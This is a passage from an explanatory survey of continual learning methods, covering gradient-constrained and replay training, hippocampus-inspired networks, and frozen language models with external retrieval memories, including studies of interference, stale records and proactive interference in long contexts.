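Row k of G is gₖ, and the solution gives g̃ = g + Gᵀv. When the new gradient would harm some old tasks, GEM therefore adds just enough of those tasks' gradients to prevent the harm. With 20 tasks the program has at most 19 variables, so solving it takes little compute. Most of the compute goes into calculating a gradient for every old task at every step.

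On the rotated digits, GEM reached an average accuracy of 0.86 after one pass, compared with 0.53 for ordinary sequential training and 0.83 for training on shuffled data. Backward transfer was +0.05, so learning later rotations slightly improved accuracy on earlier ones. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also split CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, into 20 tasks of five classes each. GEM's final accuracy on these tasks was 0.487 with 200 of the 50,000 training images in memory and 0.654 with 5,120.

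Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, cut the cost by replacing all the constraints with one. Averaged GEM, or A-GEM, draws a random batch from the whole memory and computes its gradient g_ref. If ⟨g, g_ref⟩ is negative, the update becomes

g̃ = g − (⟨g, g_ref⟩ / ⟨g_ref, g_ref⟩) g_ref

Take a network with two weights, a new gradient g = (1, 0) and a memory gradient g_ref = (−0.8, 0.6). Their inner product is −0.8, and g_ref has length 1, so

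g̃ = (1, 0) + 0.8 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, 0.48)

The vector g̃ is at right angles to g_ref, so a small step leaves the loss on the memory batch unchanged. The loss on the new examples still falls, but at 36% of its original rate, because ⟨g, g̃⟩ is 0.36 and ⟨g, g⟩ is 1.

A constraint on the average loss can allow the loss on a single task to rise. Suppose one old task has the gradient (−0.8, 0.6) and another has the gradient (1, 0). Their average, (0.1, 0.3), has a positive inner product with g, so A-GEM doesn't correct the step and the loss on the first task rises. GEM would correct it. But GEM also blocks some steps that would have lowered the average loss, so A-GEM can do better on average accuracy.

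### Training directly on a tiny memory

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had thought it obvious that a network trained on its stored examples would overfit to them. Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019), in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, tried it anyway. In one experiment, a network learned 17 five-class tasks from CIFAR-100, seeing each new example once. Every batch combined ten new examples with ten from memory. These were the final accuracies:

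| Stored images per class | A-GEM | Replay, ring buffer | Replay, reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.9% | 56.2% | 53.1% |
| 3 | 56.9% | 60.9% | 59.7% |
| 5 | 59.9% | 62.6% | 65.5% |
| 13 | 63.1% | 64.3% | 68.5% |

A network with no memory scored 40.6%, and one that trained on all the tasks together scored 68.3%. Storing one image per class added about 15 points to the no-memory score. Reservoir sampling did worst with one image per class, when it is likely to lose whole classes, and best with five or more. Chaudhry and colleagues suggested using it until some class has only one example left, then switching to a ring buffer.

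Training directly on the stored examples, known as replay, beat A-GEM in most comparisons on four image datasets. It did worse in a few, most clearly when the memory was filled by reservoir sampling and had room for only one image per class. Replay took 116 seconds on the CIFAR-100 sequence, compared with 230 for A-GEM and 87 for training without a memory.

The two-weight example suggests why direct training does better. Replay follows the average of the two gradients, (0.1, 0.3), which lowers the new loss and the old loss at the same rate. A-GEM only stops the old loss from rising. When the gradients don't conflict, its update uses only the new task's gradient, so it can reverse earlier forgetting only if training on the new task also happens to lower the old loss.

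The worry about overfitting was still reasonable. With 85 places in the buffer, the network uses each place about 500 times over the sequence, and it memorises the contents. To see how memorising affects the network's other knowledge, Chaudhry and colleagues trained a network on one rotation of the digits and kept ten examples, one of each digit. Further training on those ten alone cut its accuracy on the first rotation from 85% to 40%. When it trained on the ten examples together with a second rotation, the new digits made it less likely to simply memorise the old ones, and it did better on the first rotation than a network that trained on the second rotation alone.

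A tiny buffer can protect earlier tasks well when the tasks are related, but poorly when they contradict each other. When rotating the digits made the second task conflict with the first, because an upside-down 2 can look like a 5, accuracy on the first task fell to 30%, which is worse than the 40% from training on the ten stored digits alone.

### Sparse replay in a language system

De Masson d'Autume, Ruder and colleagues (2019) replayed old examples much less often in *Episodic Memory in Lifelong Language Learning*. They trained BERT, a pretrained model with 110 million parameters, in one pass through 575,000 texts from five collections of news, reviews, encyclopedia articles and questions. The model received no signal when one collection ended and the next began. After every 10,000 new examples, the model trained on 100 stored ones.

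It also used the store to answer questions, by a method called local adaptation. For each test input, the system retrieved the 32 most similar stored examples and took 30 training steps on them. It then answered and discarded the changes. The steps aim to minimise

λ‖W′ − W‖² − (1/K) Σ log p(yₖ | xₖ; W′)

where W is the model's normal set of weights, W′ is the temporary set, and the sum runs over the K retrieved examples. The first term keeps the temporary weights close to the normal ones.

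They ran the experiment with several orderings of the data, and did the same for question answering, where the score measures word overlap with the correct answer:

| System | Text classification | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 18.4 | 53.1 |
| A-GEM | 66.9 | 56.2 |
| Sparse replay | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Local adaptation | 68.8 | 60.3 |
| Both, adapting to random examples | 58.2 | 59.7 |
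| Both, adapting to similar examples | 70.6 | 62.4 |
| Joint training on all the data | 73.6 | 67.8 |

In classification, adapting to similar examples added 13 points to sparse replay, while adapting to random ones added almost nothing, so most of the benefit of local adaptation came from finding the right memories. Sparse replay did worse than A-GEM in classification, unlike replay in the image experiments, but the image networks replayed a hundred times as many old examples for each new one.

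The system did not need to store every training example. With a random 10% of them, it scored 67.6 in classification and 61.5 in question answering. Its main drawback was speed, since it had to train briefly before every answer, a step called local adaptation. According to *How Relevant is Selective Memory Population in Lifelong Language Learning?* (2022), later language systems used this step less or not at all because it was slow.

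### Surprise, slow weights and spacing

Brains seem to replay some experiences more than others, and two recent methods borrow this idea. Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *SuRe*, fill the buffer with the examples that surprise the model most. The surprise of a text with T tokens is

s = −(1/T) Σ log p(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)

which is high when the model gave the actual tokens low probabilities. Earlier researchers had found that choosing by surprise worked poorly, and de Masson d'Autume and colleagues had preferred random choice after some preliminary tests.

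SuRe also has a fast and a slow learner, as in complementary learning systems theory. Both are adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to a frozen model. The fast adapter trains on new and replayed examples, and the slow one is a running average of it:

θ_slow ← βθ_slow + (1 − β)θ_fast

With β = 0.995, the slow adapter averages over roughly the last 200 steps, which smooths out brief changes. The system answers with the slow adapter.

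Hazard and colleagues tested replay with a T5 language model trained on 15 text tasks in sequence. Ordinary sequential training of an adapter gave an average final accuracy of about 4%. Reservoir replay raised this to 69.1%, and the full SuRe system reached 75.1%, close to the 76.3% achieved by joint training. Plain replay therefore accounted for about 65 of the 71 points gained.

The remaining 6 points do not all come from surprise. SuRe gives every task an equal share of the buffer, which reservoir sampling does not. A separate set of runs, with one replayed example for every four new ones, tested this difference:

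| Stored examples | Random, updated continuously | Random, equal shares | Most surprising, equal shares | Most surprising, equal shares, slow adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 69.8% | 71.5% | 71.4% | 72.1% |
| 300 | 70.6% | 72.3% | 73.0% | 74.6% |
| 500 | 69.1% | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.0% |
| 1,500 | 70.7% | 73.0% | 74.6% | 76.0% |

Storing examples in equal shares raised accuracy by 1.7 to 3.3 points at every buffer size. Choosing the examples by surprise then added at most another 1.5 points, and nothing with the smallest buffer. The slow adapter added 0.9 to 1.5 points even when the stored examples were random. The amount of replay mattered more than any of these refinements. With 300 random examples in equal shares, accuracy fell from 73.4% to 66.6% when the experimenters cut replay from one old example per two new ones to one per sixteen.

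Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FOREVER*, changed the timing of replay. Their schedule imitates the spacing of human revision, with sessions after 1, 2, 4, 7 and 15 days and so on. A model has no days, so they measure time by how far its weights have moved. The distance covered in the first 24 training steps of a task counts as one day:

day = Σ ‖θₜ − θₜ₋₁‖, summed over t = 1 to 24

During replay, the loss also penalizes moving the weights away from their values at the end of the previous task. The penalty is stronger when the weights have recently been changing fast.

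With a 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model and 2% of the old data in memory, they trained on 15 instruction-following tasks. The final score was 8.2 without replay, 34.6 with ordinary mixed replay, 42.1 with FOREVER and 48.2 with joint training. Plain replay again accounts for most of the gain. On one ordering of the tasks, they varied the spacing while keeping the amount of replay the same:

| Replay schedule, in "days" | Final score |
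|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 7, 15, … | 42.5 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, … | 42.3 |
| 1, 4, 9, 16, … | 41.5 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, … | 40.9 |
| 15, 7, 4, 2, 1 | 37.2 |

Growing gaps raised the score by up to 1.6 points over even gaps, but doubling the gap each time worked about as well as the human schedule. Removing the penalty, which is not based on human revision, lowered the score to 39.9, so the penalty contributed at least as much as the spacing did.

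### Networks modelled on the hippocampus

Other researchers have copied the hippocampus more closely. Jun, Marupudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Network Model of Complementary Learning Systems*, combined two networks. An autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it, plays the part of the neocortex. A modern Hopfield network plays the hippocampus. It stores codes and retrieves one by repeatedly applying an update such as

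z ← X softmax(βXᵀz)

where the columns of X are the stored codes and z is the current state. When β is large, nearly all the weight goes to the stored code most similar to z, so the state settles on an individual memory.

The model was trained on Split-MNIST, in which a network learns the ten handwritten digits two at a time. After each pair, the Hopfield network stored the codes of about 5% of the images. While the autoencoder learned the next pair, random noise cued the Hopfield network to retrieve old codes, and the autoencoder trained on equal numbers of these and new images. A separate classifier then identified the correct digit in 89.7% of the autoencoder's reconstructions, compared with 67.8% for an autoencoder trained in sequence without replay and 95.6% for one trained on all the digits at once.

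This is good evidence for replaying stored codes, but not for using a Hopfield network to do it. The network starts from noise and settles on a stored code, which is a complicated way to pick a memory at random. An ordinary list of the same codes might have worked just as well, but Jun and colleagues did not test one. The score measures how well the model preserves images, so it is not directly comparable with the accuracy of networks that classify the digits.

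*HiCL* (Kapoor, Mackey and colleagues, 2025; presented at AAAI 2026) uses a separate small network, or expert, for each task. Each expert has parts named after regions of the hippocampus, including the dentate gyrus, CA3 and CA1. In the dentate gyrus part, only the most active 5% of units stay active, which separates similar patterns. The system stores each expert's typical code and sends each input to the expert whose code for that input best matches its typical one. Training includes replay, a penalty on changing weights that mattered for old tasks, and a final phase that pushes the experts' codes apart.

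They tested HiCL on CIFAR-10, with ten classes of photographs split into five tasks. In the easier test, the system knows which task an image belongs to and chooses between two classes. In the harder one, it has to choose among all ten. They then removed one part at a time:

| Version of HiCL | Task known | Task unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 92.7% | 58.0% |
| Without CA3 | 92.3% | 58.7% |
| Without CA1 | 92.6% | 52.4% |
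| Without sparse activity | 55.9% | 30.7% |
| Without routing by dentate gyrus codes | 91.8% | 18.4% |
| Without pushing the codes apart | 91.6% | 19.2% |

In the main comparison, plain replay with the smaller of two buffers scored 90.1% on CIFAR-10 with the task known and 47.8% with it unknown. The larger version of HiCL scored 91.7% and 60.5%, using about a third as much computation per image, so its advantage there comes mostly from working out which task an image belongs to. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, HiCL roughly doubled plain replay's accuracy with the task known, from 31.2% to 62.8%, and tripled it with the task unknown, from 8.4% to 25.5%.

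Sparse codes and routing matter to HiCL, but they would add less to an ordinary network than the ablations suggest. Without routing, HiCL did far worse than plain replay, presumably because experts are of little use without a good way to choose among them. The CA3 part made almost no difference, even though pattern completion in CA3 is central to the biological theory. Kapoor and colleagues did not report a version without replay, so we can't tell how much of HiCL's memory depends on it.

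### A network that trains only on the buffer

*GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) tested whether replay preserves any of the network's old learning or just teaches it the old tasks again from the buffer. Its deliberately crude method stores examples as they arrive, balancing the classes by discarding random examples from the largest one. At test time, it trains a new network from scratch on the buffer alone. GDumb still beat most of the specialised methods in the comparison, usually in the tests those methods were designed for.

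Prabhu and colleagues concluded that many of the tests were too easy or too artificial. If a test limits the network's choice to a 4 or a 5, for example, the problem is much simpler than choosing among all ten digits. They also pointed out that GEM counts as a fast learner because it is given each new example only once, even though it does a great deal of computation on each.

*Rehearsal revealed* (2021) objects that GDumb is hardly a continual learner, because it starts afresh every time and transfers nothing from one task to the next. This is true, but it makes GDumb a useful control. If a continual learner can't beat GDumb, its preserved weights add little to what the buffer contains. *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024) similarly reports that fixed random features, computed from raw pixels, beat the features that networks had learned in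 online continual learning, where each new example normally appears once.

Replay sometimes beats GDumb. In what seems to be the same 17-task test that Chaudhry and colleagues used, with 1,105 stored images, reservoir replay reached 68.5% and GDumb about 62%. GDumb also needs a buffer that fairly represents everything the system has to know. With 2,000 images for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, it never exceeded 28%. GDumb would not work for a language model, because a few hundred stored texts cannot replace the general knowledge the model acquired in pretraining.

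### Comparisons at equal computation

GDumb's accuracy also depends on how long it trains. Prabhu and colleagues trained a network on 500 stored CIFAR-10 photographs and varied the number of passes. Accuracy rose from 28.4% after 8 passes to 39.9% after 64 and 47.5% after 512. *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* (2021) notes that GDumb has unlimited computation at the end of the sequence, which a system that must learn quickly from a stream would not have.

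Replay adds stored examples to every batch, so the network gets more training than it would from a single pass over the data. In one of Chaudhry and colleagues' tests, on bird species, replay with ten stored images per class reached 76.5% accuracy, while joint training on all the tasks, which should be the upper limit, reached only 65.6%. The joint network probably trained too little, since replay doubles the number of examples in each step. *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* therefore includes a joint-training control with about as much computation as the replay methods, so that the benefit of extra training isn't mistaken for reduced forgetting.

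### Storage and privacy

A memory that holds few examples may still be large compared with the network trained on it. An uncompressed CIFAR image takes 3,072 bytes, so 1,105 of them take about 3.4 megabytes. The network that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used on such images takes about 4.4 megabytes at four bytes per weight, and their largest memory, 5,120 images, takes nearly 16 megabytes. The space used for stored images might have held a bigger network instead, so a fair comparison should count the size of both the memory and the network.

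Compressing stored examples helps a great deal. *Dissecting Continual Learning a Structural and Data Analysis* (2023) used GDumb to test whether a fixed amount of memory should hold a few sharp images or many shrunken ones. Extreme shrinking raised final accuracy by 6% to 67% over the best earlier replay systems, so quantity mattered much more than detail in these tests. The system in *FETCH* (2024) passes images through a fixed, pretrained encoder and stores compressed versions of the output, which it later decompresses to train only the final part of the network. This saves space, but the encoder must already have learned something useful, and it no longer adapts to new material.

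For privacy reasons, a hospital or messaging service may have no right to keep old records for later training. Compressing or encoding a record doesn't make it anonymous, especially when the system includes a decoder that can approximately restore it. If someone asks for their data to be erased, the operator can delete it from the buffer, but this doesn't undo its effect on the weights. Pseudorehearsal avoids storing records, but a generator that has memorised its training data can still reproduce private details.

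### The stability gap

Replay also suffers from the stability gap, a temporary drop in performance on old tasks when a new task begins. This drop occurs however many old examples the system stores.

At the end of an old task, the network is close to a minimum of the old loss, so replayed examples have almost no gradient, while new examples have a large one. The network therefore moves in whatever direction suits the new task, and replay starts to counteract this only after the old loss has risen. For example, when the two-item linear model trains on both items together, its answer to the old item falls from 1 to 0.73 before returning to 1. This calculation assumes infinitely small steps, so a lower learning rate would not prevent the dip. Giving the old item ten times the weight of the new one reduces the dip, but the answer still falls to 0.95.

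GEM's constraints don't prevent the dip in performance on old tasks either. When the gradient of the old tasks' loss is zero, its inner product with any new gradient is also zero, so GEM allows the step, and the old loss rises because of its curvature. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* reports the dip in methods that use constraints as well as in ordinary replay.

Final scores don't show how much a model temporarily forgot during training, which can be a great deal. When Feng and colleagues postponed all replay until the model had finished training on each new task, the final score was 40.9, only 1.6 points below that of the full method. A company can tolerate temporary forgetting if it trains a copy of its model and releases it only after performance recovers, but a robot that has to act while it learns may need an old skill before that skill has recovered.

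## Experiments that leave the weights alone and look experiences up

Replay limits the forgetting that training causes, but it still updates the network's weights. A system can avoid this forgetting entirely by freezing its weights after deployment and keeping new experiences in an external store.

### What frozen weights guarantee

The answer of such a system to a query q is

answer = f(q, R(q, M); θ)

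where f is the language model, θ is its weights, M is the contents of the store and R(q, M) is the set of records the system retrieves for this query. New experience changes M but not θ. If retrieval returns nothing, the model computes exactly what it would have computed before it had any experience. Catastrophic interference requires a change to shared weights, so it can't happen here. Sarabadani and Tajvidiyan (2026), in *DYNA*, call their own frozen model "inherently protected" for this reason.

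The argument is valid, but it applies only to the weights θ. The answer also depends on the retrieved records R(q, M), and a misleading record in the prompt can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Sarabadani and Tajvidiyan report about 7% less forgetting than with fine-tuning. Since their model's weights never changed, any remaining forgetting must have come from retrieval or from how the model used the retrieved records.

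### From a record to an answer

Most systems of this kind retrieve passages of text, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. DYNA instead retrieves events from a graph and gives them to a frozen Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. For example, an office assistant using DYNA might record that technicians replaced the router on 3 March, the printer stopped responding on 4 March, and new chairs arrived on 2 April.

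**Writing and indexing.** The system stores each event as a point in the graph, with a description and a time. It links earlier events to later ones and gives each link the weight

w = exp(−λ|tᵢ − tⱼ|)

where tᵢ and tⱼ are the times of the two events and λ sets how fast the weight decays. With λ = 0.1 per day, the link between the router and the printer has a weight of 0.90, and the link between the router and the chairs has a weight of 0.05.

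When someone asks why the printer isn't working, the system picks out keywords and compares them with the stored descriptions. It can do this by looking for shared words or by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Either method finds the printer event. The system then takes several random walks from that event along the links, favouring heavy ones, so it usually reaches the router and rarely the chairs. A search for shared words alone would have missed the router record because it doesn't mention a printer. Finally, the system ranks the events it visited by a weighted sum of how many links an event has, how close it is to the other events, and how often the walks reached it.

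The model answers from a prompt that consists of an instruction to rely on the records, the highest-ranked events with their dates, and the question.

To keep the graph small, the system deletes events that are older than a set limit or have few links. This is risky in an episodic memory because general knowledge may not be able to replace an isolated event.

### The position of Pink and colleagues

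Pink and colleagues argue that agents working over long periods need a memory with all five of their properties. They imagine an assistant on the Linux project, which has a history of decades and more than 40 million lines of code. It would have to keep learning from that history without slowing down or getting worse. They compare existing methods with the five properties as follows:

| Method | Lasts | Open to explicit reasoning | Forms after one exposure | Concerns one occurrence | Keeps context |
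|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed context window | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retrieval of text passages | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Retrieval from a graph | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Efficient fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

The entries for retrieval describe common practice more than any limit of the method. A retrieval system can record when and why each event happened. DYNA, for example, records the time.

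Pink and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that context windows will grow until they can hold everything. They reply that this would require either too much computation or compression that loses details. The second is that a well-organised external store is enough by itself. They reply that such a store would become expensive and would eventually have to forget, so the system should not keep the weights frozen for good but periodically consolidate the store's contents into them. Their second reply is weaker, since text is cheap to store and finding the right record in a large store is a more serious problem than paying for it.

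### Latent learning in rats and transformers

Even if frozen weights prevent interference, a store of experiences helps only if the system can use them. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether retrieval lets a model use experience in ways that training does not. The hippocampus seems to matter for latent learning, which rats had shown in the early maze experiments. In 1968 Daniel Kimble and Ernest Greene reported that rats with hippocampal damage showed no latent learning, although later work suggests that some forms of it survive such damage.

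Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on four kinds of material.

Each of 4,096 codebooks replaced 40 input symbols with symbols from a set of 128. The training data contained every codebook's definition and messages encoded with it, and about half of the messages came with the definition attached. For some codebooks, the experimenters kept certain symbols out of all the messages, so those symbols appeared only in the definitions. When the model had to encode a message made entirely of those symbols without seeing the definition, its accuracy was close to zero. Yet it could recite the definition, and it could encode the same symbols when the definition was in its context window.

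The model learned 20,000 invented facts, such as "dax are fiercer than fep". It was also given the reverse, such as "fep are meeker than dax", for all but 200 of them. Despite these 19,800 examples, it got almost none of the 200 missing reversals right.

**Semantic structure.** The third test used more natural text describing 1,100 things and categories. Multiple-choice questions with 64 options required the model to rephrase facts, reverse them or combine two of them. A model trained in the ordinary way did fairly well when it could guess the answer from associations. For example, it could guess that eagles have wings if it associated eagles with birds and birds with wings. Its accuracy fell when the wrong options had similar associations.

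An agent that could see only a small area around itself had to find objects in a maze. Five of the 20 objects in each maze were never goals in training, although the agent often passed them. One version of the agent learned by trial and error from images of 3,072 mazes. Another learned to imitate the best routes through 100 mazes drawn in text characters. Both were much worse at finding those 5 objects than the other 15, though they sometimes came across one of the 5 by exploring.

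As in the example of Plato and Aristotle, the models could still reproduce what they had learned, so their low scores on codebooks and reversals don't show forgetting.

Lampinen and colleagues then gave each system what they call oracle retrieval, both in training and in testing. It placed at least one relevant past experience in the context window, along with some irrelevant ones in most of the tests. Models with oracle retrieval did very well on the codebook and reversal questions that ordinary models had failed. Retrieval helped less with semantic structure, where the benefit was clearest when associations were less useful. In the mazes, it significantly improved the search for untrained objects, but performance stayed far below ceiling. Giving ordinary models larger training batches did not produce the same benefit, and neither did retrieving irrelevant documents in the reversal test,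 so the benefit came from the content of the relevant experiences.

These gains come from ideal conditions, since the experimenters supplied the right record. In the text mazes, they chose routes from the same maze that included the goal object and began at or near the agent's current position. A deployed system would have to find such a record itself among everything it had stored.

A model also has to learn to use a retrieved experience. In the reversal data, one document in eight stated a fact and its reverse together, which gave the model practice at in-context learning. Without these documents, accuracy with oracle retrieval on the missing reversals was only about 12%. Accuracy in the codebook test was about 6% without comparable practice. Large language models probably get plenty of this practice, because ordinary text often states something and then uses it a few lines later.

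Models can sometimes combine separate facts from their weights alone. Berglund and colleagues found in 2023 that a model trained on the statements "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin" could reply in German when asked to answer as Latent's AI. Lampinen and colleagues respond that associations may be enough to produce such answers, and success rates in these experiments are usually low. They accept that developers could instead add the reversed facts to the training data, but that requires guessing in advance which questions will matter.

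### Interference between records

A prompt has room for a limited number of records, so each record added to the store can crowd out a relevant one. Suppose that one record answers a query, and that each irrelevant record has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of outranking it. Among 1,000 records, the right one ranks first with probability 0.9999⁹⁹⁹, or about 90%. Among 100,000, the probability is about 1 in 22,000. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, use the term "functional forgetting" for when a record is still intact but the system can't use it.

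Retrieving more records helps for a while. On the same assumptions, these are the chances that the right record is among those retrieved:

| Records in the store | Retrieve 1 | Retrieve 3 | Retrieve 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

On average, one irrelevant record in 10,000 outranks the right one, so the number of records retrieved has to grow in proportion to the size of the store unless the ranking improves. Li and colleagues found a similar link between the amount stored and the amount read in a test on long conversations. Reading 2,048 tokens of retrieved text instead of 512 raised the system's score by 0.9 points when the store held an eighth of the history, and by 3.8 points when it held the full history.

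Real records are not independent, however, and some compete far more than others. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*, built 50 travel-planning cases in which a valid update had replaced an older fact. They then added different kinds of records while keeping the question and the right answer the same. Harmless records had little effect, and adding more of them did not steadily worsen the results. But records that repeated the old history or conflicted with the update sharply reduced how often the agent adopted the update. They added at most eight records in this comparison, so interference does not require a large store.

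For example, a traveller who used to take trains may now prefer to fly. If the store describes eight train journeys and the system retrieves three records, all three can be about the old train journeys. Repeated wording and direct conflicts especially impaired searching by shared words, while searching by embeddings had trouble when many records were close in meaning. As in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments on weights, similarity did more harm than the amount of new material.

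Better filtering can reduce the problem. Ding and colleagues trained a small program to choose, for each query, how much to rely on words and how much on embeddings. Its choices led to more correct answers when its training included conflicting records. *MemRL* (2026) describes an agent that ignores memories below a similarity threshold and learns which of the others have been useful. To measure its forgetting, the researchers counted the tasks it had once solved but now failed, and divided by all its current failures. The average was 0.041, compared with 0.051 for a rival system and 0.073 for MemRL without its similarity threshold and the rescaling of its scores. This measure makes agents that fail often look better than they are, because it divides by their failures. But MemRL also solved more tasks than its rival over the whole run, so its lower score probably does reflect less forgetting.

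### Stale and conflicting records

A system may retrieve a record that fits the query but is out of date. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) notes that text memories can become stale, redundant or inconsistent as they accumulate, and that large collections are hard to check. An agent that acts on a false record may also write down a misleading account of the result and retrieve it in later tasks. According to *From Storage to Experience* (2026), letting a store grow without limit harms performance because errors spread in this way.

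Always trusting the newest record is too simple a rule, because someone who gives a new delivery address may have moved house, corrected a typing error, or gone on holiday for a week. Ding and colleagues also varied the wording of false memories and found that they had more influence when they looked like permanent updates or authoritative corrections than when they were merely recent. This makes such a store easy to manipulate with deceptive records.

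Li and colleagues recommend keeping the old record and noting when it was valid, where it came from and what replaced it. The system also has to revise any summary or general rule it has already made from that record. They warn against relying on summaries alone. In one study they cite, memories that a language model repeatedly rewrote became more useful at first and then less useful, while the original episodes remained competitive.

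Such maintenance is easier in a store than in the weights, but a poorly maintained store can become worse than none. In a test by Li and colleagues, a widely used memory system scored about 3 points higher with its memories than without them after 64 training dialogues, but about 12 points lower after 256. The store had not run out of space, and periodically condensing the memories did not raise the final score above the score without them.

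### Interference inside the context window

Even when the right record reaches the prompt, other items there can interfere with it. For example, if the prompt lists a patient's blood-pressure readings as 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge, a model asked for the latest reading may give an earlier one. Psychologists call it proactive interference when earlier material disrupts memory for later material, which is the reverse of catastrophic interference.

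Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, showed language models a stream of values for 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "tools". Each category received between 3 and 400 values in turn, and the models had to report the last value of each. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates. Most errors were values that had since been replaced. Accuracy also fell when Wang and Sun added interference without lengthening the text, so length alone was not responsible. Larger models stayed accurate through more updates, but a longer context window made no significant difference. Telling the models to ignore the earlier values barely helped.

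Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models the same kind of stream and asked for either the first or the last value of each category. As the number of values per category rose from 3 to 300, average accuracy fell from 94% to 25% on the first value and from 94% to 3% on the last. The models very rarely invented an answer. In 56% of the errors on the last value, they gave another value from the right category.

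The two studies differ on the effect of model size. Chattaraj and Raj found that bigger models were better at recalling the first value but not significantly better at recalling the last. They suggest the results differ because their own sample included more models that use only some of their parameters at a time, which makes total size a poor guide to capacity.

Out of a maximum of about 188, OpenAI's o1 scored 186 for first values and 22 for last values, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 and 170. A model can therefore resist both kinds of interference, and averages over models from 2025 and earlier are weak evidence of how the best current models perform.

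These tests are also harsher than ordinary retrieval. With 300 values for each of 46 categories, the prompt contains 13,800 entries, whereas a retrieval system might supply three or twenty. The results are therefore stronger evidence against putting a whole history in the context window than against looking up a few records. A store can reduce the remaining risk by marking which value is current, or by having a simple program pick the latest one before the model reads the records.

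### When stored codes stop matching

Some systems store a network's internal codes instead of the original text or images. If the network changes later, the old codes may no longer match the new ones. Suppose an encoder represents an event as (1, 0), and further training rotates all its codes by 90 degrees. The same query about that event now has the code (0, 1). Its dot product with the stored code is zero, so a search finds no similarity between them.

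Stored codes become outdated only when the encoder changes, so a fully frozen system avoids this problem. It returns when a developer replaces the encoder or consolidates experience into the weights that produce the codes. In Lampinen and colleagues' trial-and-error mazes, the agent retrieved internal states saved during each original experience, but its weights had since changed. The researchers thought this probably weakened the benefit of retrieval, though the benefit was still significant. In their other tests, the model encoded the original experience again each time.

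Keeping the originals is therefore the best precaution, because the system can compute new codes whenever its encoder changes. This takes more computation as the store grows, and a system that has discarded the originals to save space or protect privacy can't do it. Li and colleagues also point out that saved internal states work only with the model that produced them.

### Skills that can't be looked up as facts

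Retrieval can give a model instructions, but the model must already be able to follow them, just as a person can read an accurate description of how to ride a bicycle and still fall off. Patients with amnesia from hippocampal damage still improve at mirror tracing, which gives some reason to think that skills belong somewhere other than episodic memory. The maze experiments also suggest a limit to retrieval, because retrieving a relevant journey did not reliably enable the agent to carry out a long series of moves towards a new goal.

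One response is to store procedures in a more usable form. In *LifeMem*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) group past attempts that followed a similar workflow and extract a reusable skill from each group. They report less forgetting of earlier tasks and better transfer to other tasks. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* goes further and stores experience as executable code tied to objects in the environment. This code can carry out a long procedure exactly, and the agent can test it before saving it.

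This works well for skills with explicit steps, such as filling in a form or fixing a common software fault. It is less promising for recognising a faint sound or controlling a robot's grip, which depend on many small adjustments that are hard to write down. Stored procedures also include assumptions from the setting where the agent learned them. Li and colleagues warn that a workflow may fit only one version of a tool, and that using it on a task that merely looks similar can worsen performance.

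### The October 2026 survey's proposal

Li and colleagues accept in their survey that external memory moves the conflict between stability and plasticity without removing it. If the system saves everything, new records crowd out old ones, and if it saves too little, it fails to learn. *Always-On Agents* (2026) similarly describes the trade-off as returning "in an externalized form".

Their proposal, memory-centric continual learning, treats the management of the store as something the system should learn. In an inner loop, each experience eₜ changes the contents of the store according to the current rules π:

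Mₜ₊₁ = T(Mₜ, eₜ; πₜ)

In an outer loop, feedback F from later tasks changes the rules themselves:

πₜ₊₁ = U(πₜ, F)

T and U are the procedures that make these updates. The rules determine what the system saves, combines, retrieves, revises and forgets. The outer loop is much harder than the inner one, because saving something may not help until a hundred steps later, when it is difficult to tell which earlier decision was responsible. Most current systems change what they store but keep the same rules.

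Li and colleagues also divide successful memory into four stages. The store must preserve an experience, retrieval must find it, the model must use it, and using it must improve the result. They expect the least reliable stage to limit the whole system. For example, if a store preserves 99% of useful experiences, retrieval finds 60% of those, and the model properly uses 90% of what retrieval returns, about 53% of useful experiences make it through the first three stages. Perfect preservation would raise that figure by only about half a percentage point, while raising retrieval to 80% would add about 18 points.

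*REM* (2026), which studies agents that write software, concludes from earlier findings that attempts to reuse experience mostly fail at stages other than retrieval. It calls agent memory "a control problem, not a lookup problem" because the right time to recall something depends on what the agent is doing. For example, a record about fixing an error doesn't help an agent that has already fixed it.

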